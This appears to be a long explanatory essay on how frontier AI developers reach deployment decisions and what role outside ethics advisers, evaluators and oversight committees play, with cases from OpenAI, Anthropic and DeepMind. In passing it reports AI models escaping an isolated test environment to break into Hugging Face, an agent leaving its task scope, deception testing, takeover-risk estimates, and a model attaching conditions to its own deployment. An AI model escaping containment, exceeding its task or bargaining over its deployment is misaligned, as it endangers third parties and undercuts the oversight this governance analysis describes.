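# External ethics advisers and the deployment decisions of frontier AI developers

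## How AI developers decide to deploy a model, and where outside advisers come in

A company that builds an AI model decides when the model is ready for use, who may use it and on what terms, within any limits set by law. Some companies first consult external ethics advisers, who are people or bodies outside the company's staff and board. These advisers give their view of what the company ought to do, but they cannot make the decision for it.

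Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A deployment decision is the developer's choice of whether, when, for whom and under what conditions to put a model or feature into use. Release means making it available to people outside the company, for instance in a chatbot or through a paid connection for other firms' software. Internal deployment means use by the developer's own staff and systems, before a release or without one. For example, engineers may use a new model to write the company's code for weeks before any customer sees it.

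An "internal deployment decision" can mean a decision made inside the company about any use of a model, or a decision about using a model inside the company. Both are relevant here, because executives make nearly every release decision in private, and a model can cause harm outside the company before any customer has used it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of legal and policy advocates who monitor OpenAI's corporate restructuring, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

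### From the end of training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a useful example because the company published something at nearly every stage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy the company wrote for itself and last revised in April 2025, set the rules for the model. The framework covers severe harm from three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards ready before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could create new ways of causing severe harm, and the safeguards must already be working during development.

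Testing begins with automated evaluations. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and has the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get it to do. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after it is finished. If the results are inconclusive, the company can order a "deep dive", which may include specialists trying to make the model misbehave, laboratory studies or an assessment by an outside evaluator.

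Other tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company combines fixed test sets with monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployments and adversarial audits. The evidence for releasing Astra included a simulation that drew on more than 54,000 tasks from staff use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, another of its models.

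OpenAI then compiles the test results in a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report describes how the proposed deployment could cause severe harm, which safeguards address each route, how well they work and what risk remains. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own safety leaders. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* said the group's leadership rotates, with one-year terms. The chair at the time was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years.

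The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower deployment. The framework requires it to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", wording that slightly favors release. The group only advises, and OpenAI's leadership, headed by chief executive Sam Altman, makes the final decision. For major releases, the leadership also briefs the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can hold a release back.

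The last document in the process is the system card, a public report on a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on internal deployment, resistance to misuse, health, alignment and how easily the model's reasoning can be monitored, along with results from outside evaluators. The framework also commits the company to publishing its reasons for a major deployment, though it may redact or summarise them.

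Astra's route was less orderly than the rules suggest. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back certain larger runs, meant for future versions, for longer, and restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could, without human direction, find unreported flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them. OpenAI published the system card two days later.

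The 2025 framework gave little guidance at that point, because OpenAI had promised to update the rules before any model reached the Critical level and had left the safeguards for such a model largely unwritten. *Not For Private Gain* objects that the company was improvising protections "at the moment of need". The objection seems fair, although OpenAI did slow down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, tied the pace of the company's work to new safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that the new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing. There is also a dispute over whether the preparedness team behind the process still exists. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, along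 with the company's reply that the team remains.

The same process can lead a developer not to release a model. In late September, OpenAI decided against releasing the next Astra model because the new agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks, Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

Release is also ceasing to be the main checkpoint. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the same week, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. An adviser consulted only about releases will miss the earlier decisions.

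### Where outside advice can enter

Outsiders can come in at four points along this route, and what they can usefully contribute differs at each.

Outside advisers can first come in when a developer sets its principles, deciding which harms count and how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, commits the company to considering feedback from academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and governments "where appropriate" when it identifies risks. Its definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Choosing such thresholds requires moral judgement as well as engineering.

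Outside advisers can also contribute while a team is designing a feature, when decisions are still easy to change. The team may have to decide how a chatbot should respond to a distressed teenager, or whether it should ever pretend to be a friend. OpenAI's council of outside experts on well-being deals with questions of this sort.

Shortly before the final decision, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may seek independent expert opinion on the evidence. OpenAI notes that these experts need not know much about AI; a specialist in biological risk would qualify. Their opinion becomes one part of the evidence. By then the company has a finished model and probably a launch date, so acting on an adviser's objection would require much bigger changes than if the adviser had objected while the model was still being planned.

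After launch, outsiders can help interpret what users are doing with the model. The company lists expert consultation, along with monitoring and human review, among its ways of finding out whether a deployed model needs further protection. The evidence is better at this stage than before release, but some of the harm may already have happened.

OpenAI does not have to consult outsiders at any of these points. The advisory group "may opt" for an outside opinion. Under its May 2026 policy, OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and external experts inform that justification "as available and appropriate". The Preparedness Framework is somewhat firmer about testing, since it commits OpenAI to working with third parties where a deployment warrants it and good testers are available. Not For Private Gain points out that the May 2026 policy uses only "may" in the corresponding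 place, and that this is the policy whose breach exposes OpenAI to penalties in California.

The formal review also covers a narrow range of subjects. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focuses on severe harm, and OpenAI left out persuasion because it did not fit the definition. The 2026 policy includes harmful manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory. Many ordinary ethical questions, such as whether a product should encourage emotional attachment, therefore have no fixed place in the review. A company that wants advice on them has to arrange it separately.

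### Adviser, evaluator, auditor, director and oversight body

Several kinds of people scrutinize a developer's work. They answer different questions and have different powers, though news coverage often calls all of them independent experts.

| Role | Question | Power over a deployment |
|---|---|---|
| External ethics adviser | What ought the company to do? | None; the company may decline the advice |
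| Evaluator | What can the model do, or what does it tend to do? | Indirect; a result may trigger the company's own rules |
| Auditor | Does the company's conduct meet a stated standard? | Indirect; the auditor may report a failure |
| Director | What should the company do, given the board's legal duties? | A vote on the board |
| Oversight body with binding powers | May this decision stand? | A binding decision, within an agreed remit |

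The well-being council gives OpenAI advice, but OpenAI makes the decision. For Astra, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, served as evaluators, and OpenAI gave their work separate sections in the system card. Evaluators can measure how often a model deceives its users, but measurement can't settle the ethical question of whether that rate is tolerable in a product for schoolchildren.

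An auditor needs a standard to check against. OpenAI backs its information-security programme with SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside accounting firm examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. A company can pass the examination and still release something it should not have, if the standard did not cover the problem.

Meta's Oversight Board has binding powers because Meta has committed to carry out its rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects members of Anthropic's board, so it helps choose who makes decisions, but it has no say over any particular release.

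A person's job title or place of work does not reliably show whether they are inside or outside a company. Dan Driscoll, a former US Secretary of the Army, joined OpenAI in November 2026 as Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization. OpenAI describes the job as advisory, but he is an in-house adviser because he joined the company to do it. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work in a secure environment on its premises, under protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. These organizations remain outside evaluators, though they have a much better view of the company's work.

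### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The committee at the end of OpenAI's decision process began as something close to an internal advisory panel. OpenAI (2024) set it up in May 2024 with four members, including Altman, to make recommendations to the full board. In September 2024, the company re-formed it without Altman and with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee would "along with the full board" oversee launches, with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described that authority as the committee's own.

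A stronger version came out of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, which left two bodies. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit, and OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The committee belongs to the Foundation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when they reviewed the plan. The committee may require mitigation measures, up to halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend all board meetings.

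The committee can delay a release, and since 2025 it can halt one. It is less certain whether it can stop a training run or order staff to stop using a model. It oversees "model development and deployment", and a mitigation measure could be almost anything, but OpenAI and the Delaware authorities specify only that it can stop a release. The contract between the two bodies might settle the point, but OpenAI has not published it. Not For Private Gain adds that the company has not explained what it counts as a safety and security matter either. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter, the committee's chair, said the remit covers the whole range of safety issues in widely used systems, not only existential ones. The article gives a chatbot that damages people's mental health as an example of what the panel could block.

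Kolter testified in May 2026, in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that the company had not pushed back. Sworn testimony is better evidence than a policy document, but the models involved and the reasons for the delays are not public. It is also unclear what part, if any, the committee played in the decisions that led up to the Hugging Face incident.

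A non-profit has no owners who receive its profits, and any surplus must serve its stated purpose. It may still own shares, charge fees and pay salaries, so its legal form does not determine who pays for its work. The OpenAI Foundation controls the company and also holds a stake in it, which Not For Private Gain estimates is worth close to $200 billion. Under the restructuring agreements, the company must supply the Foundation with staff and resources free of charge, on terms that are not public. The advocates found no sign of any staff dedicated to helping the committee, which can halt the company's releases but whose members serve part-time. The committee may therefore depend on the company for the help it needs to judge those releases. A non-profit adviser or evaluator whose income comes from developers may be dependent on them in a similar way.

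In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, contributed early work on training models from human feedback, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He still holds the government post, and the OpenAI Foundation states that he will recuse himself in that role from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, which appears to satisfy another of the 2025 commitments, that within a year at least two Foundation directors would not sit on the company's board.

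With that background, Christiano could easily have been an external adviser, and might have given OpenAI the same opinions. But the company can release a model despite an adviser's warning that it is unsafe, whereas Christiano belongs to a committee that can halt the release. Christiano also has a legal duty as a director to the Foundation's mission, and shares responsibility for any release the committee allows.

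Board directors, like outside advisers, can be outspoken. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. Christiano added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify. By November, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes Christiano as saying of the laboratories' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now."

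### Why a company asks outsiders

The simplest reason for a developer to consult outside advisers is to get expertise it lacks. A developer employs many machine-learning engineers but probably few epidemiologists, child psychologists or moral philosophers. The outside opinions that OpenAI's advisory group may commission serve this purpose, and a company could want them even if nobody ever learned that it had asked.

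Blind spots are a different problem, because more knowledge does not remove them. People who have spent a year on a product share assumptions about it, and often own company shares that could gain value if it succeeds. The OpenAI Foundation explained Christiano's appointment by saying it needed people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The same argument applies to advisers, provided the company picks ones who disagree with it.

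A company may also consult outside advisers to gain legitimacy. Its models affect people who never bought them and have no vote in its decisions, and a decision looks less arbitrary if the company has listened to someone with no stake in the outcome. OpenAI gives a similar reason for external accountability, saying that the public, governments and other companies should be able to trust that it follows its own policy.

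Pressure can also shape how a developer oversees deployment. The Delaware attorney general reviewed OpenAI's restructuring for a year, and the powers of the company's present safety committee were among the conditions for not objecting. Legislators, journalists, customers and a company's own employees can press for similar oversight by less formal means.

Companies usually have more than one of these motives, and each calls for a different arrangement. A company that lacks expertise can take advice privately and leave it unpublished, but one that wants legitimacy has to disclose at least whom it asked, what it asked them and what it did with the answer.

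## What advisers are asked, and the forms their advice takes

A company can ask an adviser what values its models should have, whether a particular model is fit for use, or how to release something it already intends to release. It asks about values long before any launch, and about the manner of release when the launch is nearly settled. In each case, the company also chooses who will answer, what they may see, and whether anyone else outside the company will learn what they said.

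Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) discuss these choices in *How to design an AI ethics board*. They define an ethics board as a collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. This definition covers more than external advice, since it includes committees of employees and bodies with binding powers, such as Meta's Oversight Board. But most of the choices arise even when a company only invites a few experts to a meeting.

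### Five choices in designing an ethics board

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They use "responsibilities" to cover what the board is for, what it may do and what it must do. They suggest six responsibilities, and a board could have several at once.

| Responsibility | What the board might do | What limits its effect |
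|---|---|---|
| Advise the board of directors | Argue for more safety research, or against a risky partnership or investor | Directors may care more about profit or prestige |
| Oversee model releases and publications | Write a release strategy, or review a particular release | Members need expertise, resources and perhaps binding powers |
| Support risk assessments | Point out missing hazards, try to get round a safety filter, commission an outside audit | Other teams may check less carefully |
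| Review risk management practices | Test whether the company follows the law, standards and its own policies | Few members have the skills or the time |
| Interpret ethics principles | Rule on whether a project breaks one | Little changes if the principles are mainly publicity |
| Act as a contact for whistleblowers | Take a report of misconduct to the directors | Staff must trust the board, and clumsy handling can make things worse |

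Only release oversight and risk assessment deal directly with a particular model, but interpreting principles can also affect a deployment decision. For example, a board might conclude that releasing an easily misused model would violate Google's principle that its AI should be socially beneficial.

An external board is a separate legal entity that deals with the company under a contract. The contract can make the board's decisions binding, its members are less exposed to the company's internal incentives, and one board could serve several companies. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to agree to this, because it would take power away from them. An internal board gets information more easily, but senior managers can disband it when they like. Meta uses an elaborate version of the external form, in which it funds a trust, the trust funds a company, and that company contracts the individual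 members.

Schuett and colleagues favour having a formation committee appoint the first members and the board choose later ones, since the company could otherwise change the board's direction over time. They would also bar the company from removing a member over a substantive decision. The boards they looked at mostly had 10 to 20 members, and none of the external boards seemed to require full-time work. The ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, held two official meetings a year, which is not much time to check a complicated risk assessment. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting attended.

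Voting and meeting rules can determine whether a board works. If a decision requires too large a majority or too many members present, the board may never reach one. If only the company can call an extra meeting, the board cannot respond to an emergency. The board's decisions also may not bind the company. Even if a contract makes them binding, the board cannot physically stop a release. The worst legal consequence of ignoring the board is liability for breach of contract, and the contract may allow the company's directors to override the board. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of no board other than Meta's that could make binding decisions.

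The last choice is resources, meaning money, information and access to outside expertise. An external board knows what is public and what the company chooses to tell it. The company can, intentionally or not, leave things out, deliver them late or hide them in long documents. Schuett and colleagues suggest that members build relationships with a few trusted employees and cross-check what they hear, but a part-time board may not have time for this.

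Schuett and colleagues built this framework from reasoning and a handful of cases, several of them failures, so it is more useful for identifying what a company has to decide than for determining which option works. They call an ethics board an additional "layer of defense" that mostly supports or duplicates what other parts of a company do, and they think its value depends largely on who sits on it. Some developers now have standing panels, such as OpenAI's well-being council, but Anthropic and DeepMind used looser arrangements in the three cases below.

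### Advice on principles: Anthropic's dialogues

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, a document that describes the values and behaviour the company wants from them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks external reviewers for contributions and feedback. Those early exchanges grew into a larger programme. According to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, the company has held discussions with members of over 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, among them clergy, ethicists and academics. Anthropic plans to talk to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next.

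The discussions began with what Anthropic calls moral formation, or how a good character develops and becomes firm enough to resist pressure, such as the temptation to flatter a user. Anthropic hopes the answers will inform the constitution, the values it trains into Claude, and the behaviours it tests for. The company says it does not want to align Claude with any one tradition's worldview, though PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) notes that some experts think this is not so simple.

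The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026) described one of these meetings. Anthropic hosted about 15 Christian leaders from churches, academia and business for two days in late March. Greg Cootsona, who directs an organisation that advises technology companies on ethics, attended and wrote about it in AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens*. The participants had agreed to the Chatham House Rule, which allowed them to disclose what was discussed but not who attended.

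Cootsona's account shows how hard it can be to use such advice. The group heard about an earlier discussion of how Claude should respond to a user whose despair might lead to self-harm. A Catholic participant had suggested that Claude remind the person that they are a child of God and that repentance offers a way back. A Buddhist thinker had said the problem was attachment and cited the teaching that people have no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to integrate both perspectives, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could do that. The two answers rest on different views of what a person is, and Anthropic has to decide how one model will respond to Catholics, Buddhists and everyone else.

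Cootsona also left thinking that there is "no single room where AI decisions are made", and unsure what it would mean for Anthropic to follow everything the visitors said. In Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, Cootsona recalls Anthropic's staff saying that the questions had become too big for them. That sounds more like a request for help thinking than a request for approval of a product.

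At least one session led to an experiment. In a meeting with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, the conversation kept returning to the role other people play in moral development. A mentor, for example, can serve as an external conscience for someone under pressure to act against their own values. To see whether a model could use something similar, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Anthropic reports that Claude called the tool just before consequential actions and often noted its own conflict of interest. Several internal evaluations showed markedly lower rates of misaligned behaviour when the tool was built into Claude's decision process.

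Anthropic gave no figures and has not yet established why Claude behaved better. The content of the reminder may have helped, or calling the tool may have helped simply by interrupting the task and prompting further reasoning. Comparing the reminder with a tool that causes the same interruption but returns something neutral would help show which explanation is right.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a similar comparison on different models. The researchers trained the models in a way that discouraged refusals, then tested them on harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. They began the model's reasoning either with a sentence about checking the request against its constitution or, as a control, with one that only restated the problem. The constitution sentence produced a lower rate of harmful answers in 11 of 12 training runs. The two openings led to different outcomes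 in 677 of 3,458 pairs of request and model. In 524 of those 677, the model refused after the constitution sentence and answered after the neutral one.

So the content of a reminder can have an effect beyond that of the pause, although most of the damage from these models' earlier training remained. The researchers inserted the reminder in this experiment, whereas in Anthropic's, Claude decided when to call the tool. Anthropic's result may therefore depend partly on the model recognising a risky moment, but neither experiment tests that separately.

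The advisers in this case contributed an analogy, and Anthropic's researchers turned it into a tool and a test. In its account, Anthropic does not link the result to any decision about whether or how to release a model. This is normal for advice on principles, which affects a model, if at all, through training and evaluation months later, by which time many other people have also influenced the model.

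The confidentiality of the meetings makes those effects even harder to follow. Elizabeth Dias of the New York Times interviewed 20 religious and philosophical thinkers who had taken part in Anthropic's efforts, and Christopher Olah, the co-founder who began approaching them in the autumn of 2025. Her September 2026 article, which The Salt Lake Tribune carried as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), reported that many participants had to sign non-disclosure agreements covering Anthropic's unpublished research. The company also required that key aspects of many conversations stay confidential.

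A developer has ordinary reasons to protect unpublished research, and it would probably have shown its visitors much less without some promise of secrecy. But under such a promise, an adviser can describe a conversation in general terms and still not be free to give the evidence behind a worry. The effect of these agreements on an adviser's independence is a further problem.

According to the article, Anthropic held the meetings to learn how to apply long traditions of moral thought to its models and to raise the possibility that AI systems might be conscious. Mois Navon, a rabbi and former computer engineer who wrote a dissertation on the ethics of machine consciousness, noticed over dinner that Olah and his colleagues talked about Claude as if it were a conscious being. To some participants, Anthropic seemed quite concerned with protecting Claude. Many told Dias that they had arrived sceptical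 and left willing to take the question of AI consciousness seriously, and a few left convinced. The meetings therefore gave Anthropic some influence over its advisers. Anthropic is open about wanting to share what it knows, but a person who formed a view of AI consciousness in these meetings, from evidence that only Anthropic holds, is less able to correct the company on that subject.

### Advice on one model: the welfare assessments of Claude

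Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked the much narrower question of whether the model, then its most capable, might have welfare. A being has welfare if things can go well or badly for it in a way that matters morally, and such a being is called a moral patient. Anthropic ran its own tests and brought in Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies AI welfare.

Eleos relied on long interviews. It began with a snapshot of Claude Opus 4 saved before training had finished, then checked its findings on the final model. Anthropic's system card for the model reprints Eleos's summary, which has four findings.

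Claude readily used words for experience, such as "satisfied", to describe itself, but it almost always added that it was uncertain whether they applied. When the interviewers asked whether it consented to deployment, it often attached conditions. It rated its own welfare as positive, if it had any, and speculated that harmful requests, pressure to be dishonest and repetitive low-value tasks would make it worse. Its position on all of this changed dramatically with the conversation, and small differences in the prompt could lead it to declare itself a person whose status others were denying, or to dismiss the idea and describe itself as a pattern-matching system.

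The last finding weakens the others, especially the one about consent. When the interviewers mentioned AI welfare, Claude's conditions for agreeing to public deployment were welfare testing, continuous monitoring, a way to opt out and independent representation. When they asked in more general terms, its conditions were openness with users, safety guarantees and better accuracy. A company that wanted to respect the model's conditions would first have to know which set to respect. The answers may reflect how the model responds to cues more than any preferences it has.

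Eleos acknowledged that it was uncertain whether such interviews give reliable insight, because it is unclear whether models can report on their own internal states. It still thought the interviews gave limited evidence, since consistent and spontaneous expressions of distress would have been a cause for concern, and that they set a useful precedent. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* gives similar reasons from Eleos's director, the philosopher Robert Long, who expects models' testimony to become more meaningful as they grow more capable. Anthropic cautioned that it had trained the model to be helpful to users, not to report accurately on internal states. Announcing a discussion of the findings, NYU (2025) noted that both organisations had warned against taking the evidence at face value.

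Whether Eleos was an adviser or an evaluator here is debatable. Recording a model's responses to different prompts is measurement. But asking for the model's consent assumes that its consent might matter, which is an ethical view, and the summary lists steps a company might take. The summary did not recommend for or against release, and Anthropic released the model.

Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a tool for ending abusive conversations, and *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) notes that the company explicitly justified it on welfare grounds. The tool resembles the opt-out Claude had asked for in the interviews, but Anthropic might well have built it without hearing from Eleos, because its own tests had also given it a reason to. In those tests, Claude talked with 850 simulated users and could stop at any time, and it most often stopped conversations involving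 harmful or sexual content and privacy violations.

The system card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 has sections on another assessment by Eleos and one by a clinical psychiatrist. An online digest of the card reports that Eleos found the newer model significantly less suggestible than Opus 4 on welfare topics, though it still talked as if it had experiences and still hedged. Suggestibility was the main weakness of the 2025 interviews, so the newer model's answers are somewhat better evidence of a stable pattern. They are not yet good evidence of experience, because training could also make a model give the same answer every time. Using the same adviser again helped because Eleos could compare the two models directly.

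### Advice on how to release: AlphaFold

DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, built AlphaFold to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which biologists otherwise have to work out through slow experiments. By 2020 the company could see that AlphaFold might solve a problem that had been open for 50 years, and it had to decide what to release and in what form. Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) write in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* that many of the risks lay outside DeepMind's expertise. The company therefore consulted more than 30 leading figures in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields.

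The experts advised DeepMind on misuse, fairness and uncertainty. DeepMind concluded from the discussions that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, because so many practical barriers remained, and many of the experts argued for free and widespread access. To make access fairer, they encouraged the company to offer hands-on help to underfunded fields such as neglected tropical diseases. Their most specific advice was on uncertainty. DeepMind had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, and the experts explained why it should keep them and how to present them so that users could tell which parts to trust.

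DeepMind kept the low-confidence predictions. One benefit, The Next Web (2023) explains, is that low confidence turned out to be a good sign that a protein is inherently disordered, meaning it has no fixed shape to predict. Biologists would not find this useful information in the database if DeepMind had followed its original idea and left those predictions out.

DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, rather than the outside experts, approved the release. The committee is an internal group that meets every two weeks. Drawing on the experts' input, it endorsed a package that included open source code, a free public database with clear labels for high and low confidence, and partnerships on neglected diseases. The database later grew to more than 200 million predicted structures.

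Of the three cases, this one has the clearest link between advice and outcome, because Kavukcuoglu and colleagues describe the earlier plan, the advisers' objection and what the company did instead. But their account is the company's own, and the company later corrected another claim about the advisers' influence on the same release. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told reporters that the company had made adjustments in response to the experts' risk assessment, to be careful with viral proteins. TIME's *Google's AI Lab, DeepMind, Offers 'Gift to Humanity' with Protein Structure Solution* reports that a spokesperson later clarified that DeepMind had excluded those proteins for technical reasons. If a chief executive can be wrong about which choices came from the advisers, outsiders have reason to be cautious about a company's summary.

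The advice was also easy to take, because on the central question of harm, the experts told DeepMind that it could go ahead with a project that was already bringing it good publicity. The case shows that outside experts can improve a release, but not what DeepMind would have done if they had advised it not to release AlphaFold.

Google DeepMind's *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024) says the company consulted a broad community of experts and concluded that it could release AlphaFold 3 safely, without materially raising risk above that of other available tools. Yet the system was first published, in Nature, without open code. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* points out that Nature's editor-in-chief appeared to attribute this to biosecurity and ethical concerns, although DeepMind never explicitly did. DeepMind had consulted 50 domain experts, but readers could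 not tell whether the restriction came from their advice, the company's commercial interests or something else. A published opinion from the experts would probably have settled the question.

### What a warning is worth

An example with invented numbers helps show when advice can change a decision. Suppose that releasing a model produces a gain of 100 if it is harmless and a loss of 300 if it is harmful, counting the effects on everyone, and that the chance of harm is 20%. On average, releasing is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. Holding back is worth 0, so without further information the company should release the model.

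Now the company consults a good but fallible adviser, who warns against release in 80% of the cases where the model is harmful and in 20% of the cases where it is harmless. The table shows how much each case contributes to the average.

| Case | Chance | Company always releases | Company holds back when warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, adviser warns | 16% | −48 | 0 |
| Harmful, no warning | 4% | −12 | −12 |
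| Harmless, adviser warns | 16% | +16 | 0 |
| Harmless, no warning | 64% | +64 | +64 |
| Total | 100% | 20 | 52 |

Listening to the adviser raises the expected value from 20 to 52, so the advice is worth 32. An infallible adviser would raise it to 80. This adviser's warnings are worth heeding even though half are false alarms, because after a warning the chance of harm is 50% rather than 20%, and at 50% a release loses 100 on average.

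That result assumes that the company cares about the whole loss. Suppose instead that it keeps the full gain of 100 but bears only 50 of the harm, while users and the public bear the other 250. After a warning, releasing is still worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25 to the company, so it releases. It would have released without the warning too, so the advice doesn't change its decision. Heeding the adviser would lower the company's own average return from 70 to 62. The expected value for everyone combined stays at 20, the same as without advice.

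The adviser in this example is honest and as accurate as before, and the company may sincerely want to know the answer. The warning would stop the release only if the company bore more than 100 of the harm, or if the adviser were accurate enough that a warning meant a chance of harm above two thirds.

### Plain answers, conditions, published opinions and dissents

The adviser in the example gives a plain yes or no. An advantage of this form is that anyone who knows the answer can compare it with what the company did. But it leaves out how confident the adviser is and what would change the answer, and a company that follows a "no" gives up the entire gain.

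Conditional advice can succeed where a plain "no" fails because it requires less of the company. In the case where the company bears only 50 of the harm, suppose the adviser adds to the warning that a safeguard costing the company 10 would cut the total harm from 300 to 60 and the company's share from 50 to 10. At the original 20% chance of harm, the safeguard would save the company only 8 on average, so the company would not have paid for it without the warning. After a warning, the expected saving is 20, so the company adopts the safeguard and releases. The expected value for everyone rises from 20 to about 55.

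The AlphaFold experts gave roughly this kind of conditional advice when they told DeepMind to publish the uncertain predictions and mark them clearly. Anyone could check whether it had done so by opening the database. Advice to "strengthen the safeguards" leaves the company to judge whether it has done enough, and lets it mention the adviser's involvement either way. Conditional advice also works only if there is a sufficient safeguard that is practical to adopt. If that safeguard would take another year of work, the company will treat the advice much like a refusal.

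An adviser can also influence the company by publishing an opinion. In the example, the warned company gains 25 by releasing. It holds back if releasing against a public warning would do it more harm than that, through lost customers, lost staff or trouble with regulators. Schuett and colleagues list publication among the ways a board without legal powers can still push a company to follow its decisions. Publication also lets outsiders see the reasoning, which was missing in the case of AlphaFold 3. However, the company may share less with an adviser who is free to publish, and an opinion that appears after the launch comes too late to affect the launch. An adviser who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may be able to publish a conclusion but not the evidence for it, so readers have to take the conclusion on trust.

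A panel's single opinion can hide a disagreement. If eight members think a release is safe and two think it could be disastrous, the majority view is "safe", but a company worried about rare and severe harm would want to hear from the two. Recording their dissent preserves their reasons. It also makes it harder for the company to say later that nobody warned it, provided that someone who wasn't part of the discussion can eventually read the record. Meta's Oversight Board circulates minutes to its members within a week and does not publish them. Google planned for its external advisory council to publish a summary of its discussions, but shut the council down a week after announcing it in 2019.

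Advisers who can't get their objections heard can resign. Nine of the eleven members of Axon's ethics board did so publicly in June 2022, after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Resigning requires no permission and attracts attention, but it removes the people most willing to object. Later that year, Axon announced a new advisory council to give feedback on a limited number of products.

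## Who is qualified to give ethical advice

The adviser in the worked example was right 80% of the time. No company has a figure like that for a real ethics adviser, because people may still disagree years later about what the right answer was. A company therefore has to choose its advisers on other grounds.

A person's ethical advice can merit a hearing for three reasons. Some people are skilled at moral reasoning, and will notice that two principles conflict or that an argument would also justify conclusions that are clearly wrong. Others know the relevant field, such as child psychology or virology. Others have standing, because the decision affects them or because those affected chose them as a representative.

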